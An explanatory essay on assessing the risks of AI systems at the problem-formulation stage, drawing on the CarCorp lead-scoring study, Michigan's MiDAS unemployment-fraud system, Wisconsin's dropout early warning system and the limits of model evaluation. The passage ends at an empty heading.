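# Assessing the Real-World Risks of AI Systems When the Problem Is Formulated

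## What problem formulation is

Problem formulation is turning a goal into a task that a system can perform. The people who do it decide what the system will predict or produce, and how they will judge whether it has succeeded. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, give the example of an employer who wants personable sales staff. Software cannot search for personable people until someone defines "personable" in measurable terms. That is hard, so the employer may use sales figures instead, which are easier to monitor, and the task becomes predicting how much each applicant would sell. A model's target variable is the quantity or category it learns to predict. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, as sales are for personality in this example.

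A hypothetical benefits office might want to reduce the number of wrong welfare payments, which can be too high or too low. It could build a model that flags claims likely to involve fraud, or one that finds people who receive less than they are legally entitled to. It could also rewrite a confusing application form instead of building a model. Any of these would serve the goal as first stated, but the fraud model would lead to investigations of claimants, while the underpayment model would help claimants get money they are owed.

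Many harms of AI systems trace back to choices of this kind, so some researchers want risk and impact assessment to begin with these choices, before anyone has built a model. Early assessment means assessment at that point. Model evaluation means measuring the behaviour of an existing model, usually with quantitative tests.

### Its place in the life of a system

An AI project usually passes through six stages. A team formulates the problem, gathers and prepares data, builds a model, evaluates it, pilots it on a limited number of real cases, and then deploys it in full. Official lists differ a little. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an intergovernmental standard last revised in 2024, runs from "plan and design" to retirement, has no separate pilot, and allows for phases that repeat or come out of order.

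Problem formulation belongs to the first phase of the AI lifecycle. The US Food and Drug Administration's diagram *The AI Lifecycle expanded to illustrate per-phase considerations* puts "problem definition" under planning and design. Some schemes omit it. The Alan Turing Institute's *What is the AI Project Lifecycle?* includes a four-stage version that begins at data management, so a team using it starts with the problem already defined.

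Data miners have long known about this gap. Their most widely adopted guide, the Cross Industry Standard Process for Data Mining (2000), begins with "business understanding", a step in which a team converts a project's aims into a data mining problem. Passi and Barocas point out that the guide barely explains this conversion and that practitioners have tended to call it an art.

### A case from car finance

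Before 2017, few researchers had watched problem formulation happen. That year, a researcher spent six months working as a data scientist at a large US e-commerce and media company, given the pseudonym DataVector, and collected more than 50 interviews and 400 pages of field notes. The resulting study, which follows one project at a subsidiary called CarCorp, is the founding account of problem formulation in practice.

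CarCorp collects the details of people who want to buy a car on credit but have low credit scores or short credit histories. It sells these details, known as leads, to car dealers. A project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them, but colleagues disagreed about what quality meant. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They could all accept that a good lead brought the dealer business, so quality came to mean "financeability", or whether the dealer could arrange a loan for the person. Since dealers have different approval rules, the first workable version of the problem was a matching task in which the system would predict which dealer was most likely to finance each lead.

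The data scientists then found that although CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, few dealers had told it which loans they approved. Dealers had little incentive to do so. Without those decisions, the team could not do the matching, so it advised the business side to start collecting them. In the meantime, both teams looked for something to predict from the data they already had.

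Other companies had given CarCorp a credit score range for about a tenth of the leads, roughly 100,000. CarCorp could not get exact scores, because US law bars it from asking the credit bureaus without each person's consent, and people have no reason to consent when CarCorp makes no lending decisions. Knowing the range improved predictions of financeability, so the business team asked whether machine learning could predict it for the remaining leads. This second version of the problem replaced the first.

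The suppliers' score ranges did not line up: one used 476–525, another 451–500. While a data scientist tried to reconcile them, the business analysts suggested a shortcut. They said, based on market analysis and partly on word of mouth, that a score above 500 greatly improves a person's chances of a loan. The third version of the problem was therefore to sort leads into those above 500 and those below. Most of the overlaps no longer mattered, but the 476–525 range still did, because it included scores on both sides of 500 and held a great many records. The best models did slightly better than a coin flip. Free tax data by postal area did not help, and the team could not tell whether paid data would help without buying it first, so it bought none. Two months later the company halted the project.

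By then a credit score stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for financeability, which stood in for quality. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. Each substitution had a sensible practical reason, but the different versions of the problem would have treated borrowers differently. A person with a score of 480 has some chance of reaching a dealer who has lent to similar people before if the task is matching, but with a cutoff of 500, their details may never reach any dealer.

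It is tempting to conclude that the matching version was the fair one. Passi and Barocas do not. A matching model learns from dealers' past decisions, including any prejudice in them, while a plain cut-off might lead dealers to consider people whom they would previously have passed over. Which version is better depends on whether one cares more about access to loans or about existing bias. The staff never explicitly debated the question. They chose what to predict according to the data they had, what more data would cost and what the business needed. ("Available data" was itself partly the product of a consent rule, which is somebody's value written into law.)

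The study covers one project in one company, chosen because formulation was especially visible there, though it reports similar dynamics in several other projects. CarCorp never used the model, so the study documents no harm to any borrower. It is good evidence of how a choice with moral consequences can pass as a technical one, but weak evidence of how often this leads to harm.

### Sociotechnical systems and the abstraction traps

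Much of what shaped CarCorp's problem lay outside the software, including dealers who did not share their decisions, suppliers with incompatible ranges, and a privacy law. A sociotechnical view considers a technology together with the people, rules and organisations around it.

Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, trace the term "sociotechnical" to British researchers at the Tavistock Institute, who studied a coal mine after the Second World War. The owner had brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker. But the miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug, and the machines broke up the teams. Discontent and slowdowns offset the gains. The researchers concluded that the mine would recover its efficiency only if the owner treated the machinery and the miners' social life as a single system.

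*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) applied this thinking to machine learning. Programmers learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else, a habit known as abstraction. The paper names five "abstraction traps" that follow from this habit. The paper was aimed at research on fair algorithms, but the traps apply more widely.

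The framing trap is the failure to include the whole system in which fairness, or any other social goal, has to hold. Selbst and colleagues distinguish three progressively wider frames. In the algorithmic frame, the analyst asks only whether the model assigns the right labels to inputs, including new ones. Fairness cannot be defined in this frame. In the data frame, the analyst also examines the inputs and labels and can ask, for instance, how they affect different groups. Only the sociotechnical frame includes what people and institutions do with the output.

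One example is the risk score that some American courts use before trial. The score typically estimates whether a defendant will fail to appear at a hearing, but the defendant cares about whether the judge grants release, sets bail or orders detention. Judges see the score as a recommendation, which some follow, some ignore and some depart from in biased ways.

In an invented example, a tool recommends detention for 200 of every 1,000 defendants in each of two groups, so its recommendations show no disparity. Judges follow all the recommendations in the first group, overrule half in the second, and detain nobody else. The court therefore detains 200 of every 1,000 defendants in the first group and 100 of every 1,000 in the second, a disparity that testing the tool alone would not reveal. In the benefits office, testing only the model's flags could likewise miss a disparity in caseworkers'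 decisions to stop payments.

Designers can also fall into four other traps. The portability trap is reusing a tool from one setting, such as hiring, in another where its assumptions do not hold. The formalism trap is treating a mathematical formula as the full meaning of a concept like fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and on which people legitimately disagree. The ripple effect trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people already in a setting, as when judges begin to defer to a score because it looks rigorous. The solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology.

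Selbst and colleagues suggest working through the traps in reverse, so that the first decision is whether to build anything. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) turns the reversed list into plain questions, beginning with "is it worth designing a technical solution?" and ending with whether the framing includes everyone relevant.

It is hard to decide where the sociotechnical frame should end. A court, for example, belongs to a city whose elections change what judges do. Selbst and colleagues concede that including the entire network would lose the benefits of abstraction, and they propose a boundary around at least one technical and one social element. This is workable but leaves most of the decision to the assessor's judgement.

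### Risk and impact assessment

The usual technical definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analysis, on their account, answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. A hazard is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, but the risk of crossing it depends on whether one takes a rowboat or a liner.

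Kaplan and Garrick reject as misleading the common shortening of the definition to "probability times consequence". For example, one design for the benefits office might have a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly stopping payments to 1,000 households, while another is certain to stop them for 10. The product is 10 households in both cases. But the office can telephone 10 families and fix the error within days, which it cannot do for 1,000 families who have all missed the rent. Keeping the triplets separate preserves this difference. The damage can also have several dimensions, such as money and health, which the assessor need not combine into one figure.

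Two features of the definition suit it to early assessment. First, Kaplan and Garrick treat probability as a degree of belief, which an assessor can state and defend before the system exists and has errors to count. Second, they accept the objection that no list of scenarios is ever complete, and add an "other" category with its own probability. They note that the alternatives to a proposal also need a risk analysis, and that its list of scenarios will be just as incomplete. For example, a benefits office that decides not to build a model will keep making wrong payments with its present method.

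An incomplete list of hazards can still lead to disaster. Assessments for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant estimated the chance of core damage at about one in a million per reactor-year in full operation. According to the National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), they covered only internal events, which left out tsunamis, and they assumed that a reactor without power could draw on its neighbour. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three of the reactors could not get power from their neighbours.

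Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, still start from the triplet, but they object that it has no term for how well people, organisation and technology fit together, and they propose multiplying the risk by one. They demonstrate this qualitatively on a hydrogen refuelling system. The formula may not need the extra term, because an assessor can already write a scenario in which tired caseworkers approve every flag. The danger is that assessors with technical training will not think to write it.

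An impact assessment is a documented inquiry into whom a system may affect, how, and who is accountable for it. The practice comes from environmental law, above all the US National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect in 1970. The International Association for Impact Assessment defines an impact as the difference between what would happen with an action and what would happen without it, so an assessor has to estimate what would happen if nobody built the system. ISO/IEC (2025), an international standard, offers guidance on such assessments for AI. Its template covers benefits as well as harms, and it has clauses on timing, directly affected parties and allocating responsibilities. Risk assessment is narrower because it deals with what might go wrong.

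### Before deployment or before development

People who say that organisations should assess AI systems "in advance" may mean only that assessment should come before deployment. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Impact Assessments for Artificial Intelligence*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes assessments that begin early enough for an organisation to reduce a system's harms before putting it into use. Early assessment depends on a stronger claim, that assessment should come before development, while the organisation can still choose a different problem or decide not to build a system.

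The benefits office could meet the weaker demand without meeting the stronger one. Suppose it hires a contractor in January to build a fraud model, receives the model in September, and commissions an impact assessment in October, a month before launch. The assessors can test error rates, ask for an appeals process, or recommend cancelling the launch. But nobody asked in January whether underpayment was the larger problem, and by October the office has a contract, a budget and a finished model, all for detecting fraud. The IAIA's definition of environmental assessment places it "prior to major decisions being taken and commitments made", which here means before the office hires the contractor.

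MIT researchers used a language model to sort a large collection of AI governance documents by life-cycle stage, and found that the documents mention risks most often in connection with deployment and operation. Counting mentions is a crude measure of what a rule requires, but the result fits the pattern of assessors becoming involved late.

A team can keep changing its problem formulation after it starts working with data, so "before development" is not a precise point in time. CarCorp's staff changed their problem twice after they had begun to examine the data, and an assessment completed at the first meeting would have covered a matching task that they never built. An assessor therefore has to reopen the assessment whenever the team changes what the system will predict.

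## Why assess risk before anything is built

The argument for early assessment has four premises:

1. Some flaws lie in the problem a team has chosen, so later repairs to the model cannot remove them.
2. Changing course gets harder as a team spends money and commits itself to an idea.
3. Most tools for responsible AI assume that someone has already decided to build.
4. Only an assessment before development leaves every alternative open, including building nothing.

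Suppose the benefits office makes 1,000 wrong payments a year, of which 100 involve fraud and 900 are underpayments. A fraud model that never made a mistake would still leave the 900 underpayments in place. Improving the model can't fix this, because the flaw is in the choice of problem.

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *The Situate AI Guidebook*, trace many failures of public-sector AI to problem formulation. They worked with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community groups to write questions for agencies to discuss before committing to a tool. They argue that teams often think up a tool without studying the decisions staff make, or propose one that the available data could never support. Later fixes are unlikely to help much if the formulation stays the same.

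Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, add that a concept can be unworkable before anyone writes code, because the task demands better performance than a model can realistically deliver. Moderately accurate speech recognition is good enough for voicemail, where the listener can guess a garbled word, but not for a court transcript. They also warn that when a dataset is severely biased, methods meant to remove the bias sometimes amplify it.

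The evidence for this premise comes mostly from systems that failed. Saxena and colleagues reviewed 774 cases, 261 of them harmful, but they left out deliberate misuse and looked for harms that came from a mismatch. Their collection therefore cannot show what share of all AI harms begins with the formulation. Anyone looking back from a failure can also find an early decision to blame, whether or not it caused the harm.

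Kawakami and colleagues note that teams commonly put off discussing the limits of their data until they have invested in an idea and become reluctant to explore others. Stubbornness is part of the reason, but finishing a poorly chosen project can also be the better choice once most of the money is spent. Suppose a benefits office can afford one of two projects: a fraud model that costs $1 million and brings benefits worth $1.2 million, or a new application form that costs $200,000 and brings $900,000. At the start, the form is the better choice, with a net gain of $700,000 against the model's $200,000. But once the office has spent $900,000 on the model, finishing it costs another $100,000 and brings $1.2 million, a net gain of $1.1 million. An assessor who arrives then should recommend finishing the model, even though choosing it was a mistake.

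Many existing assessment tools document or test a model, so they can't be used until there is one, though new tools could change this. Saxena and colleagues describe the usual aim as "making the thing right" rather than "making the right thing". Some impact assessments do take place early in design, but Kawakami and colleagues say that these are not meant for group discussion of the underlying problem.

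The last premise is too strong, because an organisation can cancel a project at any time. But if it waits, it loses the chance to cancel at little expense and before the system has hurt anyone.

### What late discovery cost in Michigan

On 1 October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), partly to detect and punish benefit fraud. State law defines fraud as an overpayment caused by a claimant's intentional misstatement or omission. The *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* (2020), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how the system looked for fraud.

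The software compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software spread the money evenly over 13 weeks. For example, a person might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other eight. That person would appear to have earned $500 in every week of the quarter and hidden the wages while claiming benefits.

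The system then sent a questionnaire asking whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Claimants had 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If they did not answer, the software recorded intentional fraud. It did the same if they ticked "I needed the money", even when they had denied giving false information. The agency sent questionnaires about claims up to six years old and did not check whether the addresses were current. Penalties reached four times the overpayment, and the agency could collect by seizing tax refunds and wages. One claimant who had not replied received a bill for $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties.

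The law made intent part of fraud, but MiDAS could not establish whether a claimant had meant to mislead anyone. Its designers instead treated a failure to reply or a ticked box as intent. MiDAS made its fraud decisions with fixed rules rather than a trained model, but the flaw arose when the designers turned a goal into a task for the program.

The state later reviewed every fraud finding from the period that claimants had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency, in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reported these results (the counts of reversed cases follow from its percentages):

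| Who decided the case | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Cases reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | about 44,100 |

The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier, partial review that covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases (Associated Press, 2017). Kawakami and colleagues write that the system affected hundreds of thousands of people, but the state counted 49,910 people in all the cases where it had alleged fraud, including appealed cases.

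The state said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. A test that scored the software only on finding overpayments could therefore have made it look quite good, even though its fraud accusations were often wrong. Staff could make the fraud decision themselves, but they used the same logic trees as the software, and the state reversed 44% of the cases that had gone to an investigator.

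Claimants sued in April 2015, and that August the agency switched off automated fraud decisions after about 22 months of use. In November the US Department of Labor found that the state had broken federal law, partly because it had decided people were lying without having staff assess their credibility or intent. The refunds came to more than $20.8 million, and Bridge Michigan (2024) puts the cost of MiDAS itself at $52 million.

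The lawsuits lasted much longer than the system. Grant Bauserman, the lead plaintiff in one of them, had received a demand for $19,910 and lost a tax refund before the agency accepted that he had been eligible. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants like him could seek damages from the state. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement, more than eight years after the shutdown. A separate federal suit against two agency supervisors failed when Chief Judge Sutton held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (2023) that the remaining plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

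An early assessment could have found the central flaw, but it might not have prevented this. Asking how the software would establish intent requires only a copy of the statute, not data. But a consultant had recommended automation because staff were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud", so an assessor would have had to challenge the project's purpose, and the agency might not have listened.

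### The Collingridge dilemma

Early assessment takes place when people know least about a system's effects. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described this as a general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In 1908, to use Collingridge's example, it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. The pollution is now well known, but too much else depends on cars to change them easily.

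Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, meaning they can discover a mistake quickly and undo it with little loss. Genus and Stirling list related advice from his work, such as keeping several options open, preferring projects with low fixed costs, and continuing to scrutinise a decision for as long as debate is possible.

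MiDAS fails this test badly, because a claimant who had moved house might never see the accusation, and the time for an appeal could run out before the agency learned of its mistake. The benefits office could apply the same test to two designs on paper. In the first, the software stops a payment and sends a letter, so an error may last for months. In the second, a caseworker calls the claimant before any payment stops and finds many errors during the call. The assessor can see that errors are easier to correct in the second design, even without forecasting the error rate.

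Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody can say how much to spend without some forecast of how often and how badly things will go wrong. If the office expects 10,000 flags a year and each call costs $15, it will spend $150,000 a year on calls. That is worth spending if a third of the flags are wrong, but probably not if only one in 5,000 is.

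Croy responds to the dilemma by arguing that the effects of some new technologies are easier to predict than others. An electric car in 1990 was a new product, but people could predict its effects much better than anyone could have predicted those of the petrol car in 1908. Most proposals for AI in public services are more like the electric car. An office considering automated fraud detection today can read about what happened in Michigan and check whether its own records contain any evidence of intent. The dilemma is more serious where there are few precedents, as with general-purpose models whose abilities even their developers struggle to forecast.

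### Acting on weak evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment written for policymakers, describes an "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI is advancing quickly, while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

An agency considering one project can often buy some evidence before it decides, which a government regulating a whole technology can rarely do cheaply. Suppose the benefits office is about to sign a $1 million contract for a fraud model, which will be worthless if the office's old case files do not record why payments went wrong. For $20,000, staff can first read a sample of the files. If the files are inadequate, staff will discover this two times out of three. The expected saving is the probability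 that the files are inadequate, multiplied by two thirds of $1 million. The check therefore pays for itself if that probability is above 3%, so the office can justify it without knowing whether the probability is 10% or 40%.

Such a check is also easy to reverse, as is a delay or a small pilot. These steps are suitable when the evidence is weak, but refusing a project outright requires firmer grounds, such as a legal requirement that the design cannot meet. Approving a project on weak evidence is also risky, because a team can later use the approval to dismiss new doubts.

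### The harm of not building

A review can stop a system that would have helped people. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, treat abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself, because it may prevent a useless or unethical system or end a well-designed one that ran into practical problems.

Lay people also have mixed views. Mun and colleagues studied how members of the public see the effects of not developing particular AI tools. According to Chappidi and Singh's summary of the findings, people preferred to avoid solutionism but also feared losing the benefits of certain uses. Because these are perceptions of hypothetical cases, an assessor cannot use them to estimate how large the lost benefits would be. They do show that the people a system might serve can see drawbacks in not building it.

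The harm from rejecting a useful tool is easy to miss. If the benefits office rejects a tool for finding underpaid households, those households keep receiving too little and have no way of knowing that a tool might have found them. Unlike the people in Michigan, they don't sue. Reviewers can expect blame for approving a harmful system but very little for rejecting a useful one, which gives them a reason to be too cautious.

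The value of an early review depends on how many flawed and sound projects it stops, and on how much harm or benefit each would bring. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals are flawed and would each do $5 million of net harm, while the other 80 would each bring $1 million of net benefit. A careful review that stops 12 flawed projects and 8 sound ones prevents $60 million of harm and gives up $8 million of benefit, for a net gain of $52 million. An overcautious review that stops 16 flawed projects and 60 sound ones prevents $80 million of harm but gives up $60 million of benefit, so the net gain falls to $20 million. If each flawed project would do only $2 million of harm, the overcautious review would prevent $32 million of harm and still give up $60 million of benefit, so the public would be better off without it.

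This is a good reason to analyse the risks of not building in the same way as those of the proposal, as Kaplan and Garrick recommended for alternatives in general. It is also a reason to let reviewers give answers other than yes or no. Kawakami and colleagues developed questions about whether a project should go ahead and under what conditions. For example, the office might keep its data team but have it look for underpayments instead of fraud. Organisations also often abandon projects for reasons that have little to do with ethics, so early review is not the only thing that stops them.

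### When the problem changes

An early risk assessment can stop being valid when a team changes the problem, as CarCorp's staff did twice. Genus and Stirling report a similar criticism of Collingridge, that dividing early from late is too crude because people work out what a technology is for while developing it.

A change of settings could have been enough to make MiDAS harmful. According to the court, its specification let the agency choose among three ways of deciding each type of issue: automatically, with the system leading, or by staff alone. An assessor might reasonably have approved software that flagged discrepancies for staff to investigate. With the same software set to decide cases automatically, the agency accused people of fraud because they had not answered a questionnaire.

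An approval should list what it depends on, including what the system predicts or decides, where the data come from, and who acts on the output. If any of these changes, the approval should lapse until someone has reviewed the system again. The list has to be short, because a team that must return to the reviewers after every small change will soon stop reporting changes.

Early assessment is therefore defensible as an addition to later evaluation, but not as a replacement for it. Before MiDAS launched, a reader of its design could have seen that it had no way to establish intent, and that spreading wages over a quarter would show earnings in weeks when people had none. That reader could not have learned from the design how much of the agency's mail would come back undelivered, or how badly the agency would handle the returned mail. Michigan's auditors found that out by examining the agency's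 operations in 2015, when MiDAS had been running for more than a year and a half.

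## How this differs from measuring a model's performance

Early assessment starts from a proposal, while model evaluation starts from a working model. Most of the other differences between them follow from this.

| | Early assessment | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Should anyone build this system, and what should it do? | How does this model behave on these tests? |
| What must already exist | A goal and a proposed way of reaching it | A model that runs, and cases to test it on |
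| Evidence used | Laws, existing records, the history of similar systems, interviews | Test scores, error counts, recorded outputs |
| Who takes part | Managers, front-line staff, affected people, lawyers, technical staff | Mostly developers and specialist testers |
| Form of the result | A written judgement with reasons and conditions | Numbers that others can compare |
| Typical error | Overlooking a harm that nobody imagined, or fearing one that would never happen | Measuring accurately something that matters little |

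*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) likens assessment to an essay exam and evaluation to a standardised test. An assessor can follow the inquiry wherever it leads, while an evaluator fixes the questions in advance so that results are comparable. The two overlap a little, since an assessor can count errors in old case files and an evaluator can watch people use a model. But an evaluator who has fixed the questions is unlikely to discover that a different question mattered more.

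### Why a high score can mislead

A model can score well and still do harm, or do no good. The test may lack construct validity, meaning that it does not measure the concept its designers had in mind. Suppose the benefits office tests its fraud model against 1,000 past findings of fraud, 200 of which were wrong. A model that reproduces every finding gets a perfect score but flags 200 innocent people.

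A model may also be used in a different setting from the one where its developer tested it. The Epic Sepsis Model is a widely used hospital system that warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening condition. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that public bodies often buy such systems because they cannot build their own. A buyer then has only the vendor's figures, which usually come from a different population. A model can still work in a new setting, as another sepsis system did at a second location, but somebody has to test it there to find out.

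People may not respond to a model as its designers expect. In one large pilot, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. Testing the quality of the recommendations would not have revealed this.

Finally, a correct prediction may not lead to useful action. Suppose the benefits office builds a model that identifies 800 of the 900 households it underpays each year. The office asks all 800 to fill in the same confusing form again, and one in ten does, so the model helps 80 households. A perfect model would raise that to 90. Keeping the imperfect model but sending a clearer form that half of the households completed would raise it to 400.

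Predictions can do good when someone acts on them. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which a programme that used student data to guide advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The programme combined data with advisers' help, so the result does not show what the data would have achieved alone.

### Wisconsin's dropout warning system

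Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which predicts which children will fail to finish high school on time, is the best-documented case of accurate predictions failing to produce a benefit. The state's Department of Public Instruction launched it in 2012. By the 2014–15 school year, 52% of the schools answering a federal survey had some kind of early warning system, although there was little evidence that these systems helped.

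Wisconsin's version estimated each pupil's probability of graduating on time from more than 40 facts about the pupil in grades 5 to 8, including test scores, family income, race and school size. It then labelled the pupil low, moderate or high risk. It labelled about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk. School counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but did not require it, and each school chose what help to give.

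*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used nearly a decade of data from the department to compare the system's predictions for four cohorts of eighth-graders, about 215,000 pupils, with whether they graduated on time. Nearly 97% of pupils rated low-risk did, as did 83% of those rated moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those rated high-risk. The system scored 0.80 on a standard measure of ranking, on which random guessing would score 0.50. A score of 0.80 means that, given a random pupil who graduated on time and a random pupil who did not, the system rated the second as the greater risk 80% of the time.

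More pupils graduated than the system predicted. But schools needed to know whom to help first, and for that purpose the order of the scores matters more than the exact probabilities. An evaluator using conventional measures could therefore have judged the system a success.

#### Estimating the effect on graduation

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the labels had helped anyone to graduate. High-risk pupils were already less likely to graduate, so comparing them with the rest would not show the labels' effect. The researchers instead compared pupils just above and just below the cut-offs, who were alike except for their labels.

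The system added a margin of error of about 0.03 on either side of each pupil's estimated probability. It labelled the pupil high risk if the whole range lay below 0.785, low risk if the whole range lay above it, and moderate risk otherwise. A pupil with a score of 0.754 therefore received the high-risk label and one with 0.756 received the moderate label, although the two were nearly identical. If schools gave more help to the first pupil and the help worked, graduation rates should jump at the cut-off. Economists call a test for such a jump a regression discontinuity design.

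The researchers looked at pupils within 0.01 of each cut-off, in districts whose staff logged in to the system at least once a year:

| Change in label | Pupils compared | Estimated change in graduation rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had no effect, but they may also have had a large one. A gain of 4.8 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The study therefore doesn't prove that the system failed. It had data on 215,000 pupils, but fewer than 2,000 of them were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to help estimate the labels' effect.

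The method also measures only the label's effect on pupils near a cut-off. A pupil with a score of 0.30 might have gained more from the system, or less. Perdomo and colleagues tried a second statistical test that could detect broader effects, and it was inconclusive too.

Randomised trials of similar systems give little reason to expect a large benefit. In a federal trial with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students, schools that adopted a warning system had slightly less chronic absenteeism after a year. The researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured, such as suspensions and low grades. The schools also struggled to put the system into practice. A second trial, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results.

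#### Why accuracy and benefit came apart

A risk label can help a student only by prompting the school to act, and Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a label into effective help. They offer this as a conjecture that needs closer study of teachers at work.

They have stronger evidence for a second explanation, that finding the pupils at risk was never the hard part. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and a second only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as size, budget and local incomes. They then took the 11% of pupils with the highest predicted risk under each model. Of the group chosen with individual data, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the group chosen without it.

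The individual model was more accurate, but the difference may not matter. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is 7,150 pupils. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it will produce about 360 more graduates from either group, because both groups have plenty of room to improve. This assumes that the help works equally well in both groups, which the study could not test for any particular kind of help.

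The simpler model works because of segregation by income and race. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Identifying schools rather than individual children also allows remedies such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023), a news outlet, that prediction at the level of schools or districts offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The main drawback of this approach is that it overlooks struggling pupils in successful districts. The researchers also warn against applying their result to places with a different geography, such as New York City.

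An early assessor in 2012 could have asked what a counsellor would do after seeing a high-risk label, and whether there was money to do it. The department could have counted dropouts by school without building a model. But only the later analysis could show how little the individual data added.

The label may also affect a child. In The Markup's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023), Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee pupil, said of the labels that "you're not even giving them a chance". The estimated effect on graduation includes the harm to any pupils who left school because a label discouraged them, but not the distress of those who graduated anyway. One interview cannot show how common such distress is, but an evaluator could ask pupils about it.

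### Tests of general-purpose models

Developers of large language models publish many test results but much less about their models' social effects. Reuel and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored the detail of each evaluation from 0 (none) to 3 (enough for a reader to understand the method). The developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Part of this gap probably arose because a developer's report scored zero on every topic it left out, while the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic.

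Half of the developers' reports had nothing on sensitive content such as hate speech, 67% had nothing on bias, 83% had nothing on privacy, and about 92% had nothing on the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can test a model for bias, but they depend on the developer for facts about its workers or its energy use. In one of ten interviews with people at organisations that build models, a participant said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

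The mapping covers properties of the model. Reuel and colleagues left out effects that depend on how people use the model, such as changes in trust or inequality, and they did not judge whether the evaluations were sound. A developer could therefore score 3 on every topic without knowing whether its model has helped or harmed anyone.

A risk assessment requires more than a good evaluation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that evaluation results "alone cannot express risk", because they concern what a model can do. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, a test result can help estimate a probability or a consequence, but someone must first supply the scenario. For example, a test might show that a model writes convincing emails for a ransomware gang, which locks a company's files and demands payment. The danger is much smaller if companies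 keep good backups, which the test does not measure.

Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a prompt can alter test results, and that testers may give a model fewer attempts or poorer tools than later users will have. Turning the results into a single risk score can then make them seem more precise than they are.

They would keep the tests. They describe recent work in which researchers divide a scenario, such as a cyberattack, into steps and estimate how often each step succeeds without AI. The researchers then use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, to estimate how much a model would change those figures. Test results therefore feed into the final estimate, but that estimate is only as good as the scenario and the link between the benchmark and a real attack.

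#### ImpactBench

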